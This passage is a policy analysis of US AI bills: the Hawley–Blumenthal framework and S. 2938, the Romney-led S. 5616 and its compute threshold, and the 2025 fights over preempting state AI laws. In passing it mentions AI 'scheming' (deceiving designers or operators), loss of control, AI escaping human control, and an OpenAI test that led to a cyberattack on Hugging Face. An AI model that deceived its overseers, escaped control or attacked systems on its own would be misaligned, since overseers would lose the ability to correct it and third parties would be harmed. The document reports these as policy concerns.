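- **Consumer protection:** People would have a right to know when AI was making decisions about them and to ask for human review. Generative AI for children would face strict limits.

Combining licenses with export controls partly answers the objection that domestic rules would help China catch up, because the export controls would restrict what Chinese developers could buy. The framework does not include this argument, and its export paragraph sets no technical limits and names no agency.

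Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted news reports that the framework would become the basis of a bill, but the senators apparently never introduced one covering the whole plan. Two years later, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) still described the plan as a legislative framework that the two had backed in the previous Congress.

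### What the 2025 bill would require

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill leaves out the license, the right to sue and the export controls in their earlier framework. It keeps model testing but assigns it to the Energy Department instead of a new agency.

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that a group of senators led by Mitt Romney also used in a 2024 plan. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass a law approving it. The bill's duties apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use, so they could apply to a small company that heavily retrained someone else's covered system.

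The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up an evaluation program, which would collect data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people who design or operate it. They also include significant damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets.

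Some of these definitions are very broad. Loss of control includes any behavior contrary to an operator's instructions, so a chatbot that answered in English after being told to use French would qualify. The program would only measure the risk, but the broad definition would be a serious problem if the government could ban a model for meeting it.

Testers would try to defeat a system's safeguards, using teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. They would arrange outside assessments where feasible and give each developer a report. On request, a developer would have to provide whatever the program needed, which could include:

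- the system's code
- its training data
- its weights
- the software that runs it
- details of its training and design

No one could deploy a covered system without taking part in the program and answering these requests. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing the weights. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. A developer that refused to provide information about an unreleased system would also face this fine.

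Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new agency or funding. The program would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", if such systems seemed likely to arise.

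The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill does not end the ban on deployment with it. Read literally, the bill would then require developers to join a program that no longer existed. The same problem arises in the first 90 days, before the department has to set up the program. A court would probably avoid such an absurd result, and the sponsors could easily fix the wording.

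### One developer's path to release

Imagine that the bill becomes law on January 1 and a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. The year might go like this:

1. By April 1, the Energy Department sets up the program.
2. In May, the company starts training. The department asks for details, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run. The company might reply that the bill covers only systems already trained above the threshold, which this one will not reach until a third of the way through.
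3. In August, training ends and employees start using the model. This is not deployment, because the company has not given access to anyone outside.
4. In September, the department requests the code, weights and training details. The company provides them, and testing begins.
5. In October, testers report that the model can help an amateur break into the control systems of a power grid. They recommend stronger safeguards.
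6. On November 1, the company releases the model without adding them.

The release is probably legal, because the company took part in the program and gave the department what it asked for. The department could describe the danger in its plan for permanent oversight, due on December 27, but Congress would have to decide how to respond.

If the company had refused to hand over the weights and released the model anyway, it would owe at least $61 million by the end of December. A full year of violation would cost at least $365 million. That minimum would ruin many startups, but it is less than 2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Still, few large companies would want an open fight with the federal government.

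### Is taking part the same as getting approval?

On the most natural reading, S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill, would require developers to cooperate with the government's tests but not to pass them. This differs from a licensing law, under which developers would need the government's permission.

The bill contains neither safety criteria nor a clearance step. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) nonetheless said that a model could not go on sale until it met required safety criteria, and that the fines would apply to operating without government clearance. Axios reported more accurately that developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements.

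| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those making sophisticated general-purpose models or high-risk models | Those whose systems used more than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Agency | New independent body | Energy Department |
| Requirement | A license, conditional on testing and other safeguards | Participation in testing and answers to requests |
| Power to refuse permission | Yes | None stated |
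| Right to sue for harm | Yes | None |
| Chip export controls | Yes | None |
| Duration | Not stated | Seven years for the program |

The difference could shrink in practice because the bill does not define "participate". The department could argue that a developer has not participated until testing is complete, or keep asking for more information. A developer that released its model anyway might win in court, but it would risk fines of at least $1 million a day if it lost. Officials could therefore delay a release for some time without the standards, deadlines and appeals that a licensing law would normally include.

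The security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News made a similar point in its *Review* (2025), which called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become active regulation. The description is fair, but "certain" is too strong because the department could not reject models without another act of Congress. Still, the bill moves toward regulation by telling the department to use the test results to recommend licensing requirements.

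### The arguments over licensing

The main case for licensing is that some harms are hard to reverse. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it cannot recall the copies. A lawsuit comes only after the harm, and damages from a major disaster could exceed what the company can pay. CSET's executive director told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

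Liability in court could work alongside a license, as it would have under the 2023 framework. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators in September 2026 that ordinary liability law was flexible enough to apply to AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, which would make them pay for harm even without proof that they had been careless.

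The government already does some testing without a law, and an executive order set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Hawley called the administration's informal testing good but wanted to "firm it up", as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. Democratic senators were less satisfied and complained of unpredictable decisions and unclear standards for judging a model's risk to national security, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. S. 2938 would make testing mandatory but would not fully solve these problems, because it does not set a standard either.

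#### Would it keep out new companies?

Licensing can protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than smaller rivals can. The 10²⁶-operation threshold limits this problem. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching the threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours, or $139 million. A company that can spend that much on one training run can probably also afford the staff to answer the Energy Department's questions.

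This reply will get weaker as computing becomes cheaper and smaller companies cross the threshold, because the department could not raise the threshold without Congress. The reply also barely addresses companies that modify large models made by others. The objection is stronger against the 2023 framework, under which even a small facial-recognition startup could have needed a license.

#### Would large companies control it?

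The biggest developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so they would have a lot of influence over any agency that regulated them. They might use that influence to get weak rules, or strict ones that mainly hurt competitors. The 2023 framework tried to address this with strong conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff. The 2025 bill has no such rules of its own, although general federal ethics laws would apply.

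Large companies would gain less from capturing the Energy Department's program than from capturing a licensing agency, because the program could not deny a license to a rival. They could still try to shape its plan for permanent oversight.

The companies would still have influence without licensing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said they "can self-police", and self-policing would give them even more control. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked instead for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter did not endorse a particular bill, but its demands go further than S. 2938, which requires neither binding standards nor independent audits.

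#### Could the Energy Department do the work?

The Department of Energy is a sensible place to test dangerous systems because its national laboratories have supercomputers and experience handling nuclear secrets. But the bill provides no new money and gives the department only 90 days to start a program that needs some of the world's best security testers, whom companies would also be trying to hire.

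Under the licensing framework, a shortage of testers would delay releases if every model needed a license. Under the 2025 bill, a company that had handed over its materials could probably still release its model, but the government would learn less about it.

#### Would company secrets be safe?

A government collection of several companies' best models would be an attractive target, because a frontier model's weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and a thief could run a copy without paying for any of the training. The bill has no specific protection for trade secrets. Existing law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but that would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them.

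The department could reduce the risk by testing models on the developers' own computers and requesting copies of the weights only when it needed them. The bill allows this, because a request "may include" the weights but doesn't have to. It would be better to make this explicit in the text and add security requirements for any copies the government keeps.

#### Harm before release

People who want stronger oversight have criticized the bill on different grounds. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, praised the bill for taking superintelligence seriously but objected that it did not require disclosure before a company trained a model or used it internally. The department could arguably request some of this information anyway, but would have to know what to ask for.

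This gap is serious because a check that applies only when a company releases a model could come too late to prevent an accident during the company's own testing. In July 2026, an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing group Apollo Research, advised senators to require evaluations during development and internal use.

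### Where the bill stands

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action. The committee seems not to have held a hearing or markup on the bill.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became the second cosponsor in March 2026, after Blumenthal. Her position as a subcommittee chair might help the bill get considered, although industry opposition could still stop it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

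Blackburn also put a version of the program into her discussion draft, the nearly 300-page TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released the same month. The draft is the closest thing to a 2026 revision of S. 2938. Her office used the same name for the Energy Department program, and MeriTalk reported that certain developers would have to submit advanced systems for testing. But the draft also covers copyright, children's safety and data center permits, which gives opponents many more reasons to reject it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argued that the draft's main provisions would badly damage American technological leadership, and cited the study of nationalization as an example. S. 2938 has a similar provision, so it would probably face the same criticism.

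A narrower House bill followed on July 27. According to AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), it proposed an AI evaluation program on nuclear risks, run by the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. The bill had one cosponsor.

The summer's hacking incidents gave Hawley and Blumenthal a new argument. In September they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, saying that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported the letter, but also that Johnson did not plan to act on AI before the midterm elections and that President Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Senate Commerce chair Ted Cruz was working on a different AI bill with Majority Leader John Thune.

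Blumenthal promoted S. 2938 again on September 30, at a hearing on AI agents that hack computer systems. Hawley chaired the hearing, but his subcommittee belongs to the Homeland Security Committee and could not advance a bill that was before the Commerce Committee. A day earlier, Hawley had announced plans for another bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would revive part of the 2023 framework's liability proposal but not its licensing requirement.

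## The Romney-led framework and its compute threshold

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 license was meant to address a wide range of harms from AI. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) proposed a license that would address only a few of the worst. They described it in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues working with him on a plan for AI legislation.

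The letter focused on the danger that AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators acknowledged that much of the necessary information was already online, but worried that a single tool could bring it together for people with no expertise. They left fraud, bias, elections and jobs to other proposals.

### Duties from chip sale to release

The framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The models would also have to be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

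If a company wanted to train such a model on rented chips, the cloud provider would have to vet the company and report the rental to an oversight body. The company would have to notify the same body before training began, build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft. Before releasing the model, it would need an evaluation and a license.

The licenses would come in tiers. A company could get permission to publish the weights of a low-risk model, while a riskier model might be limited to vetted customers. Tiers seem better than a simple yes or no because many models are safe enough for some users but too dangerous to publish, which can't be undone.

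But limiting access might not gain much time. In October 2026, *Data Insights*, from the AI research institute Epoch AI, put the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. The leading open-weight model came from Z.ai, a Chinese company that might ignore an American license.

The senators offered four options for the oversight body:

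- an interagency group modeled on the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies
- the Commerce Department, using its standards institute and BIS
- the Energy Department
- a new agency

### Calculating 10²⁶

Developers can estimate training compute with a standard formula, used for example in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

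Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore uses:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

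That is 20 percent over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would use 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and fall just below it.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion per token, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the threshold.

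Outsiders often cannot do this calculation, because developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The threshold would therefore be hard to enforce unless companies had to report these figures.

### Reinforcement learning

The formula works best for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of existing text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

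Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and updating the model on it takes about six, according to *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026). Some methods also run a reference copy of the model on each attempt, which takes another two.

Suppose a company pre-trains its trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and then does reinforcement learning on attempts totaling 1.5 trillion tokens. The total depends on what the company counts:

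- Updates only: 9 × 10²⁵ + 0.9 × 10²⁵ = 9.9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold
- Updates, attempts and reference copy: 9 × 10²⁵ + 1.5 × 10²⁵ = 1.05 × 10²⁶, just above it

The framework does not say which count is right.

A bigger problem is that reinforcement learning can produce a better model with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that new reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. A company could then match the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model with roughly 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and relatively little reinforcement learning.

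The tenfold figure is rough and depends on the benchmark. Epoch also expected training compute to resume growing once developers learned to use these techniques on larger models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) made a more pessimistic case about thresholds, arguing that nearly every major AI regulation relied on an outdated belief that larger pre-training runs were the main source of progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still estimated that frontier training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020. This average could hide a slowdown, but it suggests that the most capable models will mostly continue to cross the threshold.

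### Inference compute

A model also uses compute to answer questions, a process called inference. It can often give better answers by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, but the compute this takes doesn't count toward a training threshold.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggested a rule of thumb: multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 10^0.7, or five. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold, and then uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute on a problem:

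24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8

The model might then perform like one trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶, operations. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷.

Running a model this way is expensive, and many techniques stop helping well before 10,000 times the normal compute. The gains are also largest for problems with checkable answers, so inference is probably a more serious gap for cyberattacks, which software can test, than for biological weapons, which require laboratory tests. The cost may not stop a determined attacker, who needs to solve only a few problems.

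Inference may also matter more over time. In separate work, Ord found that matching the gain from 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because they started with so little of it, but such rapid scaling will soon become impractical.

Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) pointed out that several parties can run inference in parallel and one run can store its results for another to use, so it is not always clear what counts as a single run. Ord objects that such a threshold would depend on how people used a model, while the current approach tries to identify dangerous models in advance.

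### Cheaper training and more large models

Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved each year, a capability that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in April 2024 would take 3 × 10²⁵ two years later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argued that such progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. It still favored compute as the main trigger because regulators can measure it, while tests of a model cannot cover every risk.

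A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Under European Union guidelines, the original model's compute counts toward whether a distilled version is classed as a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Romney framework has no such rule, so a small model could gain dangerous abilities from a licensed one without needing a license.

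These problems are reasons to lower the threshold, but the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. No model in Epoch AI's data had crossed 10²⁶ operations when the senators wrote their letter. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists Grok-3 as the first to do so, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With frontier compute growing fivefold each year, the threshold would have had to rise about 70-fold by December 2026 to stay equally close to the frontier. That higher threshold would have excluded models far larger than those the senators originally wanted to cover.

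No single number can solve both problems. The threshold is more useful as a first screen, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues. The framework partly used it this way, since models above it would still have been evaluated. The weakness is that nobody would have to evaluate a dangerous model below it.

### The December 2024 bill

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill based on the framework. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) kept the framework's compute threshold and narrow focus but changed much of the oversight.

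| | April 2024 framework | December 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Chips and cloud computing | Report large purchases and rentals; vet customers | Report large data centers; vet foreign customers |
| Before training | Notify the oversight body | No notice required |
| Before release | Pass an evaluation and get a license | Run a government-designed evaluation and submit the results |
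| Power to stop a release | Refuse or limit a license | Prohibit the release after a review |
| Oversight body | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Penalties | Not stated | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

FedScoop described the evaluation as a "take-home test". A developer would run it and send the results to the new AI Safety Review Office, which could then start a review of up to 90 days. If the office found that the developer had not sufficiently reduced a covered risk, it could prohibit the release. The developer could request another review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, each limited to 90 days. A developer that lost at every stage could spend about nine months on the process.

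The bill requires an evaluation and notice before release, but it forbids release only after the office has prohibited it, so it does not clearly require the developer to wait for the first review. A company could arguably publish a model's weights the day after sending in its results. The Commerce Department could probably close this gap by setting a waiting period, since the bill lets it write rules on timing. Without a waiting period, the bill would be weaker than a license in the case where prior approval matters most.

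The test could also become easier to pass. It would measure how much a model increased danger compared with what someone could do without any covered frontier model. That baseline would include help from models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. As those models improved, the baseline would rise, and a covered model would appear to add less danger.

The Commerce Secretary would recommend changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, based on what models could do. But only Congress could make those changes, so the threshold could remain outdated for years.

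The bill authorized $50 million for the office, which Congress would still have had to appropriate separately, and let it hire up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules. To review even half of the 30 models Epoch projected by early 2027, the office would have needed a large share of the country's few experts in both AI and weapons.

### The end of that Congress

S. 5616 went to the Senate Commerce Committee with 15 days left in the two-year Congress. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists introduction as the bill's only action. The bill expired on January 3, 2025, and Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate the same day. The other four sponsors stayed, and any of them could have reintroduced it.

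The committee had advanced other AI bills. It approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in July 2024, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). On December 18, the day before Romney introduced S. 5616, it formally reported the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), led by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Neither bill became law. Even if the committee had approved Romney's bill at once, the bill would have had almost no chance of passing both chambers by January 3.

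Supporters were already thinking about the next Congress. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the bill a "bipartisan launchpad" in ARI's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks*. Later bills, including Hawley and Blumenthal's, used the same threshold.

### Does a narrow scope help?

A bill limited to weapons and cyberattacks should be easier to pass than one that also covers copyright, bias and jobs, because fewer industries have a reason to object and national security appeals to both parties. S. 5616 is some evidence for this. Its sponsors were two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent, and they agreed on a detailed text that would have let the government stop a company from releasing a model.

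The bill's failure is hardly evidence against the idea, because Congress had no time to consider the bill. The reaction to the framework is better evidence, since the senators published it eight months before the bill. In May 2024, the senators who had received the letter released their own bipartisan report on AI policy, which largely sidestepped threats to human survival, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). By December, Romney's group had gained only one public sponsor.

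Later bills also offer little evidence that a narrow scope attracts support. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, covered many more harms than S. 5616 but gave the government less power to stop a release, and it had only two cosponsors a year after its introduction. The House bill of July 2026 that dealt only with nuclear risks had one cosponsor. The comparison is weak because these bills came under a different president and differed in other ways. Still, a narrow list of dangers does not address a company's main objection to S. 5616, that officials could block its product.

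In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI welcomed the framework but wanted its scope widened to cover AI systems that escape human control, even when their users mean well. S. 5616 would have forbidden the new office to require tests for anything beyond the listed risks. An AI system that hacked a company on its own might still count as a cyber risk, but one that deceived its developers about its goals might not.

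A fair test of the narrow approach would require a bill introduced early in a Congress and a committee chair willing to hold a markup. Members who objected to the government's power over releases would then have to vote on that power, and sponsors could learn whether weakening it won more support than shortening the list of dangers.

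## Attempts to override state AI laws in 2025

Congress had passed no oversight law when Romney's bill expired in January 2025. But by mid-May, lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) took that count from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws. AI companies wanted Congress to preempt the state laws, that is, displace them with a federal law on the same subject.

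Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Companies generally asked for one national rule and preferred that it be light. Their opponents answered that Congress had no national rule to offer. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who later cosponsored the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, said Congress could not "call for a moratorium on these things" until it had passed its own law.

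This tied preemption to federal oversight. Companies stood to gain a lot from a federal AI law, and people who wanted duties for developers could offer support for preemption in exchange for those duties.

### What happens to a 24-hour rule

Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious incidents within 24 hours, and Congress is considering a federal rule that allows 72. Congress could treat the state rule in several ways:

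- **Full preemption:** The federal rule replaces the state's. Developers have 72 hours everywhere, and no state can demand a faster report.
- **A temporary pause:** The state cannot enforce its 24-hour rule for a set number of years, after which it can. A pause does not create the 72-hour rule, so unless Congress also passes that, developers have no deadline in the meantime.
- **A federal floor:** Developers everywhere must report within 72 hours, but the state can keep its stricter 24-hour rule. The Clean Water Act works this way for pollution standards, as ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, explains.

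If the federal law did not address state rules, courts would have to decide whether it overrode them. A developer could obey both rules by reporting within 24 hours. But a court can also strike down a state law that is an obstacle to Congress's purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019). A developer might argue that Congress chose 72 hours to give engineers time to investigate before reporting.

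### The ten-year ban

House Republicans first tried to override state AI laws through President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved its part of the bill 30 to 24 along party lines, and the House passed the whole bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

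The proposed moratorium, reprinted in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. It would have imposed no federal duties on AI companies in exchange. The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million, but only to modernize its own computer systems with AI.

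Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed dozens of laws that the ban would block. Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, included:

- California's requirement that developers publish information about their training data
- Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination
- bans on software that sets rents, in Colorado and several cities
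- civil lawsuits over sexual or election deepfakes
- rules on how state agencies buy and use AI

Cantwell opposed the ban and read it broadly, and its definitions supported her reading. They covered any process based on statistical modeling or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision. A bank's ordinary credit-scoring formula might qualify.

The House exempted laws with criminal penalties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said states could also keep enforcing consumer protection laws that did not target AI, but the text was less clear. It joined the conditions for its other exemptions with "and", so on a literal reading a law could qualify for them only if its main purpose was to make AI easier to adopt. Few fraud laws have that purpose, though a court might still have let states enforce them by deciding that the laws did not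 regulate AI.

Most of the laws on Cantwell's list dealt with everyday uses of AI rather than catastrophic risks. California did not enact SB 53, its transparency law for frontier developers, until that fall. The House ban would have made the law unenforceable until 2035.

### A condition on broadband money

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Its main drawback for them was the Byrd rule, which lets any senator challenge a provision that has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes and Republicans had 53 seats, so a plain ban on state laws would probably not have survived a challenge.

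Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs Senate Commerce, therefore rewrote the ban on June 5 as a condition on federal broadband grants. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) includes the text. To receive the money, states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The condition covered much the same laws as the House ban, but it had no exemption for criminal penalties and still set no federal duties for AI companies. A draft released on June 25 renamed the ban a "temporary pause".

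Cruz said the condition applied only to $500 million in new money, which states could decline. Cantwell argued that it could reach the whole $42.45 billion program, and used Utah as an example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding and State*. Utah had been counting on $317 million and had a law requiring some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. If the new money followed the same proportions as the old, Utah's share would be:

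$317 million ÷ $42.45 billion × $500 million ≈ $3.7 million

Utah could keep its law by giving up about $4 million under Cruz's reading, but could lose $317 million under Cantwell's. The wording gave Cantwell's reading some support, because it restricted money provided under "this section", which governs the entire program. A June 27 draft fixed nearly all of these problems, according to *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the pause.

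### The 99–1 vote

Cruz then negotiated with Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law against imitating a performer's voice without permission. Their compromise cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, images and voices, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this condition probably undid the exemptions. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that it left general consumer protection and civil rights laws alone. That may be right, but it would not have reassured a senator mainly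 concerned about a law on AI imitations.

Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1. Even Cruz voted for it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the broader bill, voted against it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Trump signed the bill three days later without any limit on state AI laws.

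The margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, and one of the ban's critics agreed that it had looked likely to survive hours earlier. Opponents needed four Republicans to join all 47 members of the Democratic caucus for a majority, and they had three in Blackburn, Susan Collins of Maine and Josh Hawley. Once the provision was going to lose, other Republicans had little reason to go on record for it. The vote shows that few senators wanted to defend the ban in public, but it is weaker evidence of how many would accept preemption as part of a different deal.

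### Who opposed it, and why

Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. State lawmakers, 260 Republicans and 259 Democrats, signed a joint letter against it. Child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders also opposed it.

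Opponents of the ban on state AI laws had different reasons. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders defended states' rights. Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the ban would let companies sell dangerous products with "no rules and no accountability". Because they could all reject a ban without agreeing on what federal law they would accept, the coalition was much better suited to blocking a bill than to writing one.

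Supporters argued that conflicting state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China and hurt small firms most. Supporters included Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's AI law but backed a moratorium to give Congress time to write a national one, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said Europe would never let its member countries regulate AI on their own. The comparison is awkward because the European Union had passed its own AI law.

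The burden of complying with a patchwork of state AI laws depends on how the laws differ. If states only set different reporting deadlines, a company can meet the shortest one everywhere. Compliance is harder if states define "incident" differently or require different documents, especially for startups, which have fewer lawyers.

Obernolte made a better argument for acting early. He said state legislatures had resisted a federal privacy law because they felt ownership of the laws they had already written, and he expected the same to happen with AI. But this is a reason for Congress to write a national rule soon, and a ten-year ban would have removed much of the pressure to do so because companies would already have had what they wanted most.

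### The defense bill attempt

Republican leaders tried again in November to override state AI laws, through the fiscal 2026 defense bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise promoted the idea, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, led the push. On November 18, Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

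The sponsors never settled on a public text, so it is hard to say exactly what Congress rejected. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) reported several competing drafts, including one that mirrored California's new frontier law. A draft like that would have left developers with roughly the duties they already had in California, but it might have prevented other states from going further. By the end, the proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding a federal framework, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

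The defense bill was not subject to the Byrd rule, but it needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged fellow Democrats to oppose the entire bill if it included a moratorium. The leaders of the Armed Services Committees were also wary, and 36 attorneys general wrote to object. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in a separate letter that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

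Everett (2025) reported in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* that congressional leaders would not let the dispute block the defense bill. On December 2, Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Sacks lost the preemption provision he wanted, but negotiators also dropped the GAIN AI Act, which he opposed, that same week.

### The December executive order

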